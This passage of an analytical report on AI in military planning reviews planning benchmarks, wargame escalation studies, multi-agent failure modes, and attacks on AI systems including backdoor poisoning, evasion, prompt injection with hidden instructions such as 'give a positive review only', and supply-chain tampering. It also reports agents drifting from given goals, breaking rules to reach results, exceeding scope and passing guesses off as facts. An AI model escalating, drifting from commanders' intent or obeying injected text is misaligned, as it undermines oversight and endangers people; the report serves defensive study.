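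Computer scientists test planning with puzzles in which every step can be checked automatically. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4, the best model tested, produced a correct plan in about 12 percent of cases. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested o1-preview, an early model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. It solved almost 98 percent of the standard block-stacking puzzles, but only about 24 percent of larger ones that needed at least 20 steps. When given puzzles with no solution, o1 correctly called 27 percent of them unsolvable and wrote a full, impossible plan for 54 percent.

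Models have improved greatly since then, so these percentages are weak evidence of what a headquarters would see in 2026. The last result still matters because sometimes the most valuable thing a staff can tell a commander is that the mission can't succeed with the forces available, and a tool that always returns a plan will hide this.

Early military trials were fairly encouraging. Jensen and Tadross (2023), in *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning*, describe an exercise at Marine Corps University in which officers used a language model to explore an adversary's options and test their own ideas. They found the model helpful for asking questions, provided the officers understood how it worked and didn't treat its answers as fact. The paper describes one group's experience and is not a controlled comparison.

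Goecks and Waytowich (2024), at the US Army's research laboratory, used GPT-4 models to write courses of action for a simulated battle built on the video game StarCraft II. Their system, *COA-GPT*, produced plans in seconds, let a human ask for changes in ordinary language, and did better overall than two older AI methods, although its own side took more casualties. Running the plans in a game engine is a useful test because an impossible order, such as one to cross a broken bridge, would fail. But the test can only reveal problems that the engine's designers included, and a video game leaves out most of the work of supplying an army.

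### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force compared software with human staffs in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Teams of software developers, mostly from private companies, worked with Air Force battle managers in Las Vegas. Human crews and the new software then produced courses of action for simulated combat problems. The software did not have to be a language model, so the results apply to AI planning tools more broadly.

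Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer involved in the work, said in September 2025 that in one comparison the machines produced about ten courses of action in roughly ten seconds, while the human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. But not all of the machines' plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as relying on a type of sensor that wouldn't work in the weather at the time. Claude concluded that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

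The Air Force later announced much better results for the machines. The best software produced options that were viable and tactically valid 97 percent of the time, and machine recommendations came up to 90 percent faster than those from traditional methods. Human crews took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their options met that standard. If these figures are right, the human plans were more likely to fail than the best software's on this task, contrary to the usual worry.

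That result is important, but the comparison somewhat favours the machines. The 97 percent is the score of the best of several tools, while the 48 percent describes the human crews as a group. If five tools had scored 97, 80, 70, 60 and 50 percent, their average would be only about 71. The best human crew may also have scored well above 48. A fair comparison would use the average for both groups, or choose the best tool and the best crew in one round and test them again in another.

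The Air Force also organised the experiments and announced the scores itself. Whether a plan is "viable and tactically valid" is partly a professional judgement, so it matters who the judges were and whether they knew which plans came from a machine. An outside team could resolve much of the doubt about the scores by judging the same plans without knowing their origin.

Even with a 97 percent success rate, staff still need to check the options a tool offers. If it offers ten and each has an independent 3 percent chance of being unworkable, there is about a 26 percent chance that at least one is unworkable. Claude's weather example suggests that the unworkable option won't look obviously wrong. But a staff that needs 19 minutes to write its own options could spend ten minutes checking the tool's and still finish sooner.

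### Crisis simulations

Researchers have also put language models in charge of simulated countries. The best-known early experiment is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each game, a single model ran all eight countries, which chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, over 14 turns. All five models tested showed some escalation, often in sudden jumps that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. The most violent model was a basic version of GPT-4 without the later training that companies use to make models safer and more helpful. A headquarters would be unlikely to use that version unmodified.

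That design couldn't show whether people would have behaved any better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts agreed considerably on the broad response but differed on individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. When a model simulated a discussion among the players, the simulated players were unrealistically harmonious. Telling the model that the players were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference. This is a serious weakness if a staff wants to use a model to predict how a particular enemy commander will react.

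Later work found large differences between models. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios. Some, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, favoured escalation noticeably more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. A headquarters that replaces one model with another could therefore unintentionally change the slant of the advice it receives. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic may force Maven's users to make such a replacement.

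Fairly simple measures can also reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, added two non-technical interventions to an earlier wargame study's design and substantially reduced escalation throughout the game. They argue that calls to keep language models out of national security work are premature. Their result suggests that some of the earlier aggression came from how researchers set up the models, so a careless set-up could bring it back.

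Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, but full strategic nuclear attacks were rare. The models reasoned in detail about deception and credibility, but none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under severe pressure. Better reasoning did not, by itself, make them more restrained. Other models have since surpassed all three, so the result may not hold for the systems on sale in October 2026.

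These experiments can show that a tendency exists, compare models under the same conditions and measure how much a prompt's wording matters, but they can't show how often a real headquarters would receive dangerous advice. The models usually play a head of state who acts alone, while a staff officer mostly asks for a draft that several people will read and change. The scenarios also begin in a crisis, and listing a nuclear strike among the permitted actions may suggest one. The game has no real casualties, and a model may treat it as fiction.

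In the case of the Chinese ship, the chatbot gave a wrong answer about some cargo, and people who believed the answer planned the operation themselves. As far as anyone has reported, the chatbot never recommended boarding the ship or weighed the risk of war with China. A simulation that asks a model what a country should do next would not have tested for a factual error that people then act on. A more informative experiment would give the same ambiguous intelligence to two groups of real staffs, one with a language model and one without, and compare the reports and orders they produced.

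## What new failures appear when AI agents act over many steps or together?

In the case of the Chinese ship, the chatbot gave a wrong answer and people carried out the steps that followed. An agent can carry out those steps too. It might look up the manifest, query a signals database, write the report, send it to a planning agent and store the conclusion in memory for the next analyst. A mistake at any step becomes input for the later ones, possibly before anyone has read it.

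### The whole run

Testers can judge a classifier one output at a time, but whether an agent's step is right often depends on the steps before it. The same order to shell a road may be correct if the agent first confirmed that a friendly column had left, and disastrous if it didn't. Richard and colleagues therefore treat the trajectory, the full sequence of steps, as the unit of behaviour. An agent that produces an accurate fuel estimate may have cancelled a real delivery by mistake while working it out.

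Long runs also make small error rates matter. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, a task takes 50 steps, a single wrong step ruins the result, and the errors are independent of one another. The chance that the whole task goes right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605, or about 61 percent.

The agent would finish about 13 percent of 200-step tasks. To finish 90 percent of 50-step tasks, it would need to get about 99.8 percent of its steps right.

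Real errors tend to cluster. Suppose that in one mission out of ten the agent misreads the format of its map and then makes a mistake on 10 percent of its steps, while in the other nine it makes none. Its average reliability is still 99 percent per step, but it now completes about 90 percent of missions, more than if the errors were spread evenly. However, a unit whose map is misread has almost no chance of a correct result. A second copy of the agent would probably misread the map too, so using it as a checker wouldn't help much.

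Self-correction can also raise the 61 percent figure. If the agent repairs 80 percent of its errors before they do harm, only 0.2 percent of steps contain an uncorrected error, and the figure rises to about 90 percent. The agent can correct a draft this way, but not an order that a battalion has already carried out.

An agent's early mistakes can also make later ones more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more mistakes when their input contained their own earlier ones. Telling them to check their work did not fully solve this. Showing a small open model only its most recent turns helped considerably, while taking a majority vote of several answers barely helped. But that test used a task in which old steps could safely be forgotten. A military planning agent that sees only recent turns may lose information it still needs, such as a report that a bridge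 is closed.

The 61 percent figure therefore illustrates how errors compound. Forecasting how a real agent would perform would require measuring how its errors cluster and how many it corrects.

### Seven properties of agents

Richard and colleagues list seven properties of agents that matter for testing and command. The consequences below follow their reasoning, which relies largely on invented headquarters scenarios.

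| Property | What the agent does | Consequence for command |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent memory | Keeps information across sessions and changes of operator | An incoming officer inherits its earlier conclusions, including wrong ones |
| Objective flexibility | Changes its priorities as the situation changes, without an instruction | The commander may not know which priorities now apply |
| Expanding integration | Connects to more databases, tools and agents after approval | Links between headquarters change without the responsible commanders agreeing to it |
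| Open-ended action space | Works out actions that nobody listed in advance | It becomes unclear which actions the commander has authorised |
| Proactive information seeking | Chooses which sources to query | The picture has gaps wherever the agent didn't look |
| Accumulated non-determinism | Lets small random differences build up from step to step | Two staffs with the same problem get different plans, and get them at different times |
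| Multi-agent coordination and delegation | Hands tasks to other agents, often in ordinary language | Software takes over coordination that staff officers used to do and check |

Very different actions can look alike in a log. In one of the scenarios, an agent that allocates forces proposes two reassignments. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. An officer who approved "routine reassignments" in advance probably didn't mean to include the screening unit. But in practice, the permissions on the agent's tools set the limits of its authority.

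An agent that maintains a maritime picture identifies gaps in it and queries ships and aircraft to fill them. If the agent misses a gap, it never sends the query that would have revealed the gap.

Expanding integration is most awkward in a coalition. Each country's system comes with its own rules of engagement, secrecy rules and chain of authority, and connecting it changes which headquarters exchange information, though engineers may treat the connection as a technical job. The shared picture may become more consistent while it becomes harder to tell which country is responsible for a given entry.

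### Guesses that become sightings

Persistent memory is useful at a change of watch, when one officer hands over to another. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that keeps a task group's operating picture current across these handovers. It passes on its inferences along with the observations without marking which is which.

Suppose an enemy frigate disappears from radar behind an island at 02:00 while moving south at 15 knots. The agent assumes that the frigate has kept its course and speed, and stores its 06:00 position as 60 nautical miles further south. At 06:00 the officer who saw the track vanish goes to bed. The relieving officer mistakes the stored position for a sighting and therefore sends the only patrol aircraft to search somewhere else.

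An hour later a ship picks up a faint radio signal from the south. The agent attributes it to the frigate because its memory places the frigate there, though the frigate may still be behind the island. The picture now appears to contain a sighting and an independent confirmation, but both depend on the same guess. A fusion system can make a similar error by counting one report twice.

People also pass on guesses as facts, especially when tired. But the relieving officer can ask a colleague, "How do you know?", and may learn that the track vanished at two o'clock. If the agent stored the position without the calculation behind it, it has no record from which to answer and may make up a plausible source.

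Correcting the original entry may not be enough either. By the time someone notices the error, the agent may have used the position in a summary, and a planning agent may have copied it. Richard and colleagues cite research in which a system kept both old and corrected memories and could not determine which were valid. If several agents share a memory, one bad entry can mislead all of them, so their agreement is not evidence that the entry is right.

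Wiping the memory at every change of watch would stop this contamination, but the headquarters would lose the continuity it wanted from the agent.

No public account describes a military agent doing this during an operation. However, the failure requires only that a system store an inference without labeling it as one, which is an easy design mistake to make.

### Initiative or misread intent

An agent that coordinates several levels of command may have to change priorities before staff can meet. Richard and colleagues point out that a change prompted by new intelligence can look exactly like one caused by the agent misreading the commander's intent.

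Suppose a division commander orders air defences to protect a bridge until the division crosses it on Thursday. On Wednesday, an AI agent moves a battery from the bridge to a fuel depot. This would be good initiative if new intelligence pointed to an attack on the depot, because the division can't cross without fuel. But the agent may instead have been treating "protect the bridge" as "keep total losses from air attack low", and moved the battery because the depot contains more to lose. The battery receives the same order in both cases. Subordinate headquarters then rearrange their plans around the move, so it gets harder to reverse with every hour.

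Objective drift occurs when the goal an agent pursues moves away from the goal it was given. In experiments cited by Richard and colleagues, agents could drift gradually when they worked with long contexts, deliberated for a long time or came under pressure from their environment. In other tests, many leading models broke their rules when doing so helped them reach a result, and newer generations were not reliably better. These were not tests of military systems. A related problem occurs when agents exceed their authorised scope in cyber work.

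An agent can also keep pursuing a goal for too long. Some agents with high overall success rates adapted slowly when a user changed the objective mid-conversation. In a headquarters, such an agent might keep reserving trucks for Thursday's crossing after the commander cancelled it. A rule that forbids an agent to change its priorities would therefore fix one failure but cause this one.

Researchers have proposed several measures of drift, but none is standard. A staff could at least rerun the agent several times without the new intelligence. If the battery stays at the bridge in those runs, the intelligence probably caused the move. That result wouldn't show that the agent had correctly represented why the bridge mattered.

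### Four ways in which teams of agents fail

Many agent systems have an orchestrator, an agent that divides a job among other agents and combines their results. Richard and colleagues describe four ways such a system can fail even if each agent passed its own tests.

Joint inconsistency occurs when outputs that are each valid on their own contradict each other when combined. Suppose a brigade has to cross a river on Thursday morning, and an orchestrator hands the planning to three agents. The sustainment agent, which handles supplies, has fuel trucks arrive at 05:00 and allows two hours for refuelling, so the brigade can start crossing at 07:00. The strike agent schedules artillery fire on enemy guns across the river from 05:00 to 06:00, assuming the brigade will be crossing then. The collection agent, which handles reconnaissance, sends a drone at 06:30 to confirm the guns' positions before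 the artillery fires.

Each plan is feasible on its own. The trucks can make the journey, the artillery has the ammunition, and the drone is free at 06:30. But if all the plans were carried out together, the artillery would fire at unconfirmed positions and stop an hour before the brigade could move. A logistics expert who checked only the fuel plan would find nothing wrong with it.

A written summary could describe all three plans accurately and still hide the conflict: "The brigade will refuel before crossing, artillery will suppress the enemy guns during the crossing, and a drone will confirm the targets beforehand." The conflict appears only when someone writes down the times. If the orchestrator had set the crossing for 07:30 at the start, only the artillery plan would have had to change, with the guns firing later. In a human staff, the logistics and artillery officers would probably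 have found the conflict when they compared schedules. When an orchestrator takes over this exchange, that check can be lost.

Propagation means that an error gains authority as it moves from agent to agent. The Chinese ship report gained authority when it took on the standard format. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case from an experiment in which teams of agents estimated probabilities. In a team arranged as a sequence, later agents did not check whether the evidence from earlier ones had any substance, and the team settled on a confident figure. Having agents criticise one another isn't guaranteed to prevent such errors. In another case from the same experiment, peer criticism suppressed a correct minority view. These are individual cases and provide little evidence of how often either failure happens.

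Emergence is behavior by a team of agents that nobody can trace to one member. For example, one agent might send drones to the sectors with the most reports of enemy activity, while another writes reports from the drones' footage. A sector that starts with slightly more reports gets more drones, which produce more reports. After a day, headquarters may have a detailed picture of one valley and know almost nothing about the next. Both agents worked as intended, and testing either one alone wouldn't have shown the loop.

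Configuration is how designers connect the agents, including who assigns work and who checks it. Richard and colleagues cite research in which the choice of framework, the software that connects the agents, affected performance about as much as the choice of model. They also cite a review of ten recent coordination designs, seven of which had reported effects smaller than the normal variation between runs of the same system. A vendor therefore needs many repeated runs to support a claim that its agents work better as a team.

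### What went wrong in 1,642 runs

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), from Berkeley, is the most detailed public record of how agent teams fail. It covers 1,642 trajectories from seven frameworks, in which agents wrote software, solved mathematics problems and did general assistant tasks using models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Six experts read about 150 of the trajectories, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and derived 14 failure modes from them. Three annotators then refined the definitions until they agreed closely on how to apply them.

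System design accounted for 44 percent of the failures, misalignment between agents for 32 percent, and poor checking of results for 24 percent. The most common individual failure was agents repeating steps they had already finished. Agents also often acted against their own stated reasoning or failed to recognise that a task was complete.

In one run, a supervising agent tried to log in to a phone app with an email address. A second agent had the app's documentation, which gave the username as a phone number, but the agent reported only that the login details were wrong. The supervisor didn't ask why, and they kept failing to log in. In another case, a team of agents wrote a chess program that passed review because the code compiled, although none of them had checked it against the rules of chess.

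Adding a check against the task's overall purpose improved one framework's success by 15.6 percent with the same underlying model. Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models won't be enough by themselves. Their experiment supports the weaker claim that design matters, but it didn't test a much better model.

The frameworks failed on 41 to 86.7 percent of their tasks, but they attempted different tasks, so these rates can't be used to rank them. OpenAI's o1, a language model, labelled most of the trajectories. In a comparison with human experts, it found only 77 percent of the failures they had marked. All the models are now old, and none of the tasks was military. The list of failure modes is probably more useful to a headquarters than the percentages.

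### How much do teams amplify errors?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents worked separately and the software joined their outputs without comparing them. Agents in decentralised teams debated with each other, those in centralised teams worked under an orchestrator, and those in hybrid teams did both. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. The six benchmarks covered web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line tasks.

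| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 |

Marshall (2026), in *The Digital Battle Staff*, an essay that recommends military staff organisation as a model for agent teams, wrongly attributes the figure of 17.2 to decentralised teams. The original paper gives 17.2 for independent teams and 7.8 for decentralised ones.

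The 17.2-fold figure from Kim and colleagues measures trace-level amplification, which they define as the extra computing work that coordination failures create and estimate from the text the agents generate. It is not a ratio of failure rates. Single agents failed on about 53 percent of tasks, so no team could fail 17.2 times as often. Independent teams failed on 63 percent of tasks, about 1.2 times the single agents' rate. Centralised teams failed about as often as single agents, and decentralised teams slightly less often.

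Even when errors are rare, a team of agents without checks can fail more often than a single agent. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows that if agents work on separate subtasks and make independent errors, the team's failure rate is at most the single agent's rate times the number of agents. Three agents that each fail 1 percent of the time would fail as a team just under 3 percent of the time.

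Results varied more by type of task than the averages suggest. In financial analysis, centralised teams raised the success rate from 35 to 63 percent, because one agent could read company filings while another read the news. In Minecraft planning, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, with independent teams succeeding 17 percent of the time compared with the single agent's 57 percent. A single agent could craft an item in three steps. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and used much of its budget on messages. By analogy, agent teams may help a headquarters read many unrelated reports but do badly at sequencing a river crossing.

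In the clearest statistical result, extra agents tended to bring little or no benefit once a single agent already succeeded on about 45 percent of tasks. The amplification factor did not significantly predict performance after the researchers accounted for their other measures of coordination. They gave every arrangement the same total budget, so each agent in a team had less to work with than a lone agent. A headquarters willing to pay for more computing might get better results. Two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks per combination, newer models have overtaken all nine models tested, and no benchmark involved an enemy or a chain of command.

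Coalition systems may fail in ways that the Berkeley list leaves out. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the list came from agents that shared an orchestrator and a workspace, and examines agents that keep their information private. Some listed failures, such as losing a shared conversation history, don't arise among these agents, but new ones do, including "undiscovered capability". In a coalition, an orchestrator might report that no images of a river crossing exist because it never discovered that an ally's agent had them.

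## How can an enemy make the system fail?

The failures described so far were unintended, but an enemy can cause many of the same errors deliberately and time them for the hour before an attack. The table sorts attacks by the part of the system they reach, because that largely determines what access the attacker needs.

| Point reached | Attack | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Poisoning | A way to put material where developers collect data, or to change its labels |
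| Sensor input | Evasion and decoys | Presence in the sensor's view |
| Retrieved text | Prompt injection | A way to get text into something the model will read |
| Software supply chain | Tampered code, models or updates | Control over a supplier's product or one of its components |
| Communications link | Jamming and false position signals | Usually a transmitter within range |

Armies have long experience of decoys and jamming, but there seems to be no officially confirmed case of an enemy poisoning a military AI model or planting instructions in text the model read. The public evidence on those two attacks comes from experiments and civilian products.

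### Poisoned training data

An attacker can poison a model by adding or altering training examples so that the model learns something false. If this lowers the model's accuracy generally, ordinary testing should reveal it. A backdoor is harder to find because it changes the model's behaviour only when a particular trigger is present.

An enemy could add pictures of rocket launchers with an unusual painted mark to a detector's training data and label them as civilian lorries. The detector would still learn to recognise unmarked launchers, and its test score would be normal if no test image contained the mark. In wartime, marked launchers would appear as lorries on the staff's map.

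Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor that made language models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for every size of model they tested, although the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. So adding more clean data doesn't necessarily protect a model. But writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and teaching a model a subtle falsehood about an enemy's forces might take many more documents.

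The closest case outside the laboratory is Pravda, a Russian network of websites that publishes huge numbers of articles few people read. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, asked different questions and found disinformation in only 5 percent of answers. They think chatbots cite such sites mainly when better sources are missing. Neither result isolates the effect of poisoned training data, because a chatbot may instead find the articles by searching the web when it answers.

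An enemy can also influence a military detector's training data without breaking into anything, because much of that data is pictures of the enemy. If an army parks dummy launchers in the open for months before a war, the other side may end up training its software to identify the dummies as real launchers.

### Decoys and evasion

A decoy produces an icon for something that isn't there. Evasion hides a real object from the detector or makes the detector mislabel it. An attacker who has a copy of the model can design patterns that exploit its weaknesses. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, and their classifier misread it in about 85 percent of video frames filmed from a moving car.

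Much cruder methods can also work. Scharre (2023) describes in *Four Battlegrounds* how American researchers trained a detector to spot marines, then challenged eight marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The detector had learned to recognize people walking, so the marines were deliberately causing a distribution shift.

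Wooden copies of American rocket launchers in Ukraine drew at least ten Russian cruise missiles within weeks, according to a Ukrainian official quoted in The Washington Post's *Ukraine lures Russian missiles with decoys of U.S. rocket system* (Hudson, 2022). Nothing public suggests that AI chose those targets, but a decoy good enough to fool an analyst will probably also fool a detector trained on analysts' labels.

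If an enemy has 10 launchers and 30 convincing decoys, a detector that finds all 40 objects will produce a map on which only a quarter of the launcher icons mark real launchers. If a tool then assigns 12 missiles to 12 of those icons, the missiles will hit three launchers on average, however well the tool ranks weapons.

### Instructions hidden in text

A language model receives its user's request and the documents it has retrieved as a single stream of tokens, and nothing in the stream reliably separates instructions from information. An attacker can exploit this by writing instructions into a document. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake, Abdelnabi et al., 2023) demonstrated the attack and pointed out that the attacker doesn't need access to the chatbot, only to something it will later read.

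In a headquarters, that text might arrive in a captured document, a public web page or a ship's cargo declaration. An enemy could use it to make the model leave a unit out of a summary that otherwise looks normal to the officer reading it. An agent is more exposed than a chatbot because it may also use its tools to carry out the enemy's instructions.

People have already tried to manipulate civilian AI systems with hidden instructions. In July 2025, Nikkei found instructions such as "give a positive review only" hidden in 17 research papers, evidently aimed at reviewers who use AI to read papers. In June 2025, the security firm Aim Labs disclosed that a single email could have made Microsoft's office assistant leak a company's internal data without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customer had been affected. GenAI.mil also offers commercial assistants, but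 the results of any similar tests on its versions are not public.

### The software supply chain

A command platform contains code, trained models and updates from many companies, so an attacker who can't break into a headquarters may be able to break into one of the platform's suppliers. Russian intelligence broke into SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software, and hid code in an update that around 18,000 customers installed in 2020. It then broke further into a much smaller number of them, including nine federal agencies. The purpose was apparently spying, but someone with similar access to a command platform could also alter detections before they reached the map, even if every sensor and model worked correctly.

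AI adds a new type of component, the trained model. Some model file formats can carry ordinary program code, which runs when someone loads the model. In 2024 the security company JFrog found around 100 models with malicious code on Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, though some may have been researchers' experiments.

### Jamming and false positions

Jamming drowns out a signal with noise. The feed stops, and the map keeps showing the last known positions as if they were current unless the software marks them as old. A headquarters also loses a camera with each drone that is lost. *Meatgrinder* (2023), by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the British think tank RUSI, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to Russian electronic warfare.

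False position signals can be worse than missing ones because the feed continues. In June 2021, tracks from the Automatic Identification System, which ships use to broadcast their positions, showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. *Positions of Two NATO Ships Were Falsified Near Russian Black Sea Naval Base* (Sutton, USNI News, 2021) used harbour webcams to show that both ships were still in Odesa. It isn't known who created the false tracks. Fusion software that relied on them would have shown two NATO warships outside a Russian base.

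### Attack or fault?

An attack can have the same effect as an innocent fault, and the operator sees only the effect. A drone feed may stop because of enemy jamming, but also because of friendly jamming, a hill in the way or a flat battery. The system may show a launcher as a lorry because of a backdoor or bad light.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, uncovered a major supply-chain attack in 2024 because logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual, a delay most people would have tolerated. Someone had spent over two years winning the trust of the volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, and then hidden a backdoor in it.

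Operators also have good reason to suspect a fault first. Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 map freezes are attacks. The map then freezes just as enemy columns start to move, and such timing is 20 times as likely in an attack as in an accident. The odds of an attack rise from 5:995 to 100:995, a probability of only about 9 percent, so an officer who assumes a fault and restarts the software will usually be right. If the freeze is an attack, the enemy gains time until a second or third oddity changes the officer's mind.

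Waiting to learn whether a fault or an attack caused the failure is risky because the two require conflicting responses. After a fault, the staff want the system back quickly, and a restart may be enough. After an attack, they need to isolate the affected machines, preserve the evidence that a restart might erase, and recheck all the system's output since the attacker got in.

Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes a small example from a test of the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control platform (NGC2). Monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether an attacker had compromised it. Their conclusion is not public. During the same event, some soldiers lost access to parts of the platform because of connectivity problems. Others were still learning to use their tablets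 and so kept whiteboard maps, which would have been useful whatever caused the loss of access.

### The Army's memo on NGC2

Investigators can tell an attack from a fault only if the system records what its users and software did. An early NGC2 prototype apparently kept no such record. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, a chief technology officer at Army headquarters who was responsible for authorising the prototype, signed an internal memo that rated it "very high risk". Breaking Defense obtained the memo, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk,'* (2025) carries Reuters' account of it.

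Chiulli wrote that any authorised user could open all the platform's applications and data, whatever their clearance or need, and that the platform kept no log of what they did. It also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One contained 25 high-severity vulnerabilities, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities awaiting assessment. Chiulli thought an enemy was likely enough to gain lasting, undetectable access to justify the rating. In *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau also quotes a complaint about "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

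The published passages describe ordinary software weaknesses and don't mention poisoned models or prompt injection. These weaknesses would still help with most of the attacks above. With no access restrictions, for example, one stolen password would have exposed everything. None of the passages says that an enemy had broken in.

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, replied that the memo was part of a process for sorting and mitigating vulnerabilities. According to Collins (2025), Garciga said the Army had done this work with the developer. Anduril, which leads the team of companies building the prototype, called the report "an outdated snapshot" of problems that normal development had already dealt with. Palantir, one of its partners, said that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform". Even if that is true of Palantir's own component,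 the combined system could still be insecure.

The timing partly supports the Army's reply. dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2* notes that the problems surfaced before the planned expansion to a whole division, which is when a security review ought to find them. But Anduril had boasted of a working prototype eight weeks after winning the contract, and the review found that the prototype lacked basic controls. Congress also had doubts, and the Washington Times (2025) reported in December that the defence bill then under discussion would withhold half of the programme's development money until there was proof that the system worked.

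By August 2026, NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Army officials told Axios that each application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before entering the platform, and that scanning continues while it is in use. They also said that Army Cyber Command has tested the platform's defences over the past year. U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) calls NGC2 "ready to scale". These assurances all come from the Army, and no outside body appears to have published a check of whether the weaknesses in the memo are gone.

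### Defences and their limits

Data provenance is a record of where each item came from and who has changed it. It can expose a training image from an unknown source and help fusion software detect that two reports share one origin. But an item with a flawless record can still mislead, as when the army's own drone takes a genuine photograph of a wooden decoy launcher. And when a language model is trained on much of the public internet, nobody can check the origin of every document.

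Input checks reject data that is implausible or looks hostile, such as a ship that jumps 50 miles in a minute or a document that contains commands. But a patient attacker can keep a false track within plausible speeds, and filters for hidden instructions have a poor record so far. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence got past most of them over 90 percent of the time. A strict filter may also reject true reports, because a real surprise attack looks implausible too.

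Access control limits what each user and program can reach, and therefore how much harm a successful attack can do. An agent that reads web pages should not also be able to give orders to units. But people tend to find ways around controls that are hard to use, such as an earlier NGC2 tablet's requirement that soldiers type long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles. Commanders had the vendors replace this with a single login. Access control also does little to stop an insider from misusing access that their job requires.

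An independent sensor exposed the false ship tracks. A wooden launcher may fool a camera but still look too cold in infrared. The benefit of a second sensor depends on the two sensors making independent mistakes, as with a second check on a classifier. If a drone and a radar vehicle both use GPS to find their own positions, an enemy who falsifies the GPS signal will cause both to misplace what they detect.

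Red-teaming means having one's own people attack the system as an enemy would. It is probably the best way to discover that the other defences don't work, but a red team finds only the weaknesses it thinks to test for, in the version of the system it was given. Under the US defence act for fiscal 2026, the Secretary of Defense may not abolish certain red teams that support operational testing without first providing Congress with a certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

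### Sections 1512 and 1513

The same act, which became law on 18 December 2025, contains two sections on the security of military AI. One of them, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), concerns the Pentagon's own practices. It gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to put a department-wide policy into effect. The policy must address prompt injection, tampering with models, malicious model files, data leaks and supply-chain attacks, among other threats. It must cover a system's whole life, set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, and include training for staff. The Secretary also had to review current practice and report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026, including on the risks from AI software that staff use without authorisation.

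*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon buys from contractors, including its source code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model has learned). The framework must address data poisoning, counterfeit parts, insider threats, tampering and theft, with the strictest requirements for the most capable systems. The Secretary must then write these requirements into the procurement rules, after weighing their benefits against how much they would slow AI development. Ferraro (2026), in *CMMC For AI?*, points out that Congress set a deadline of 16 June 2026 for a progress update but none for the framework itself.

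Neither section mentions jamming, false position signals or decoys. The term "adversarial tampering" in section 1513 might cover some of these, but an enemy who builds a wooden launcher as a decoy hasn't tampered with an AI system. A contractor could therefore meet every listed requirement and still deliver a detector that an enemy can defeat with a cardboard box.

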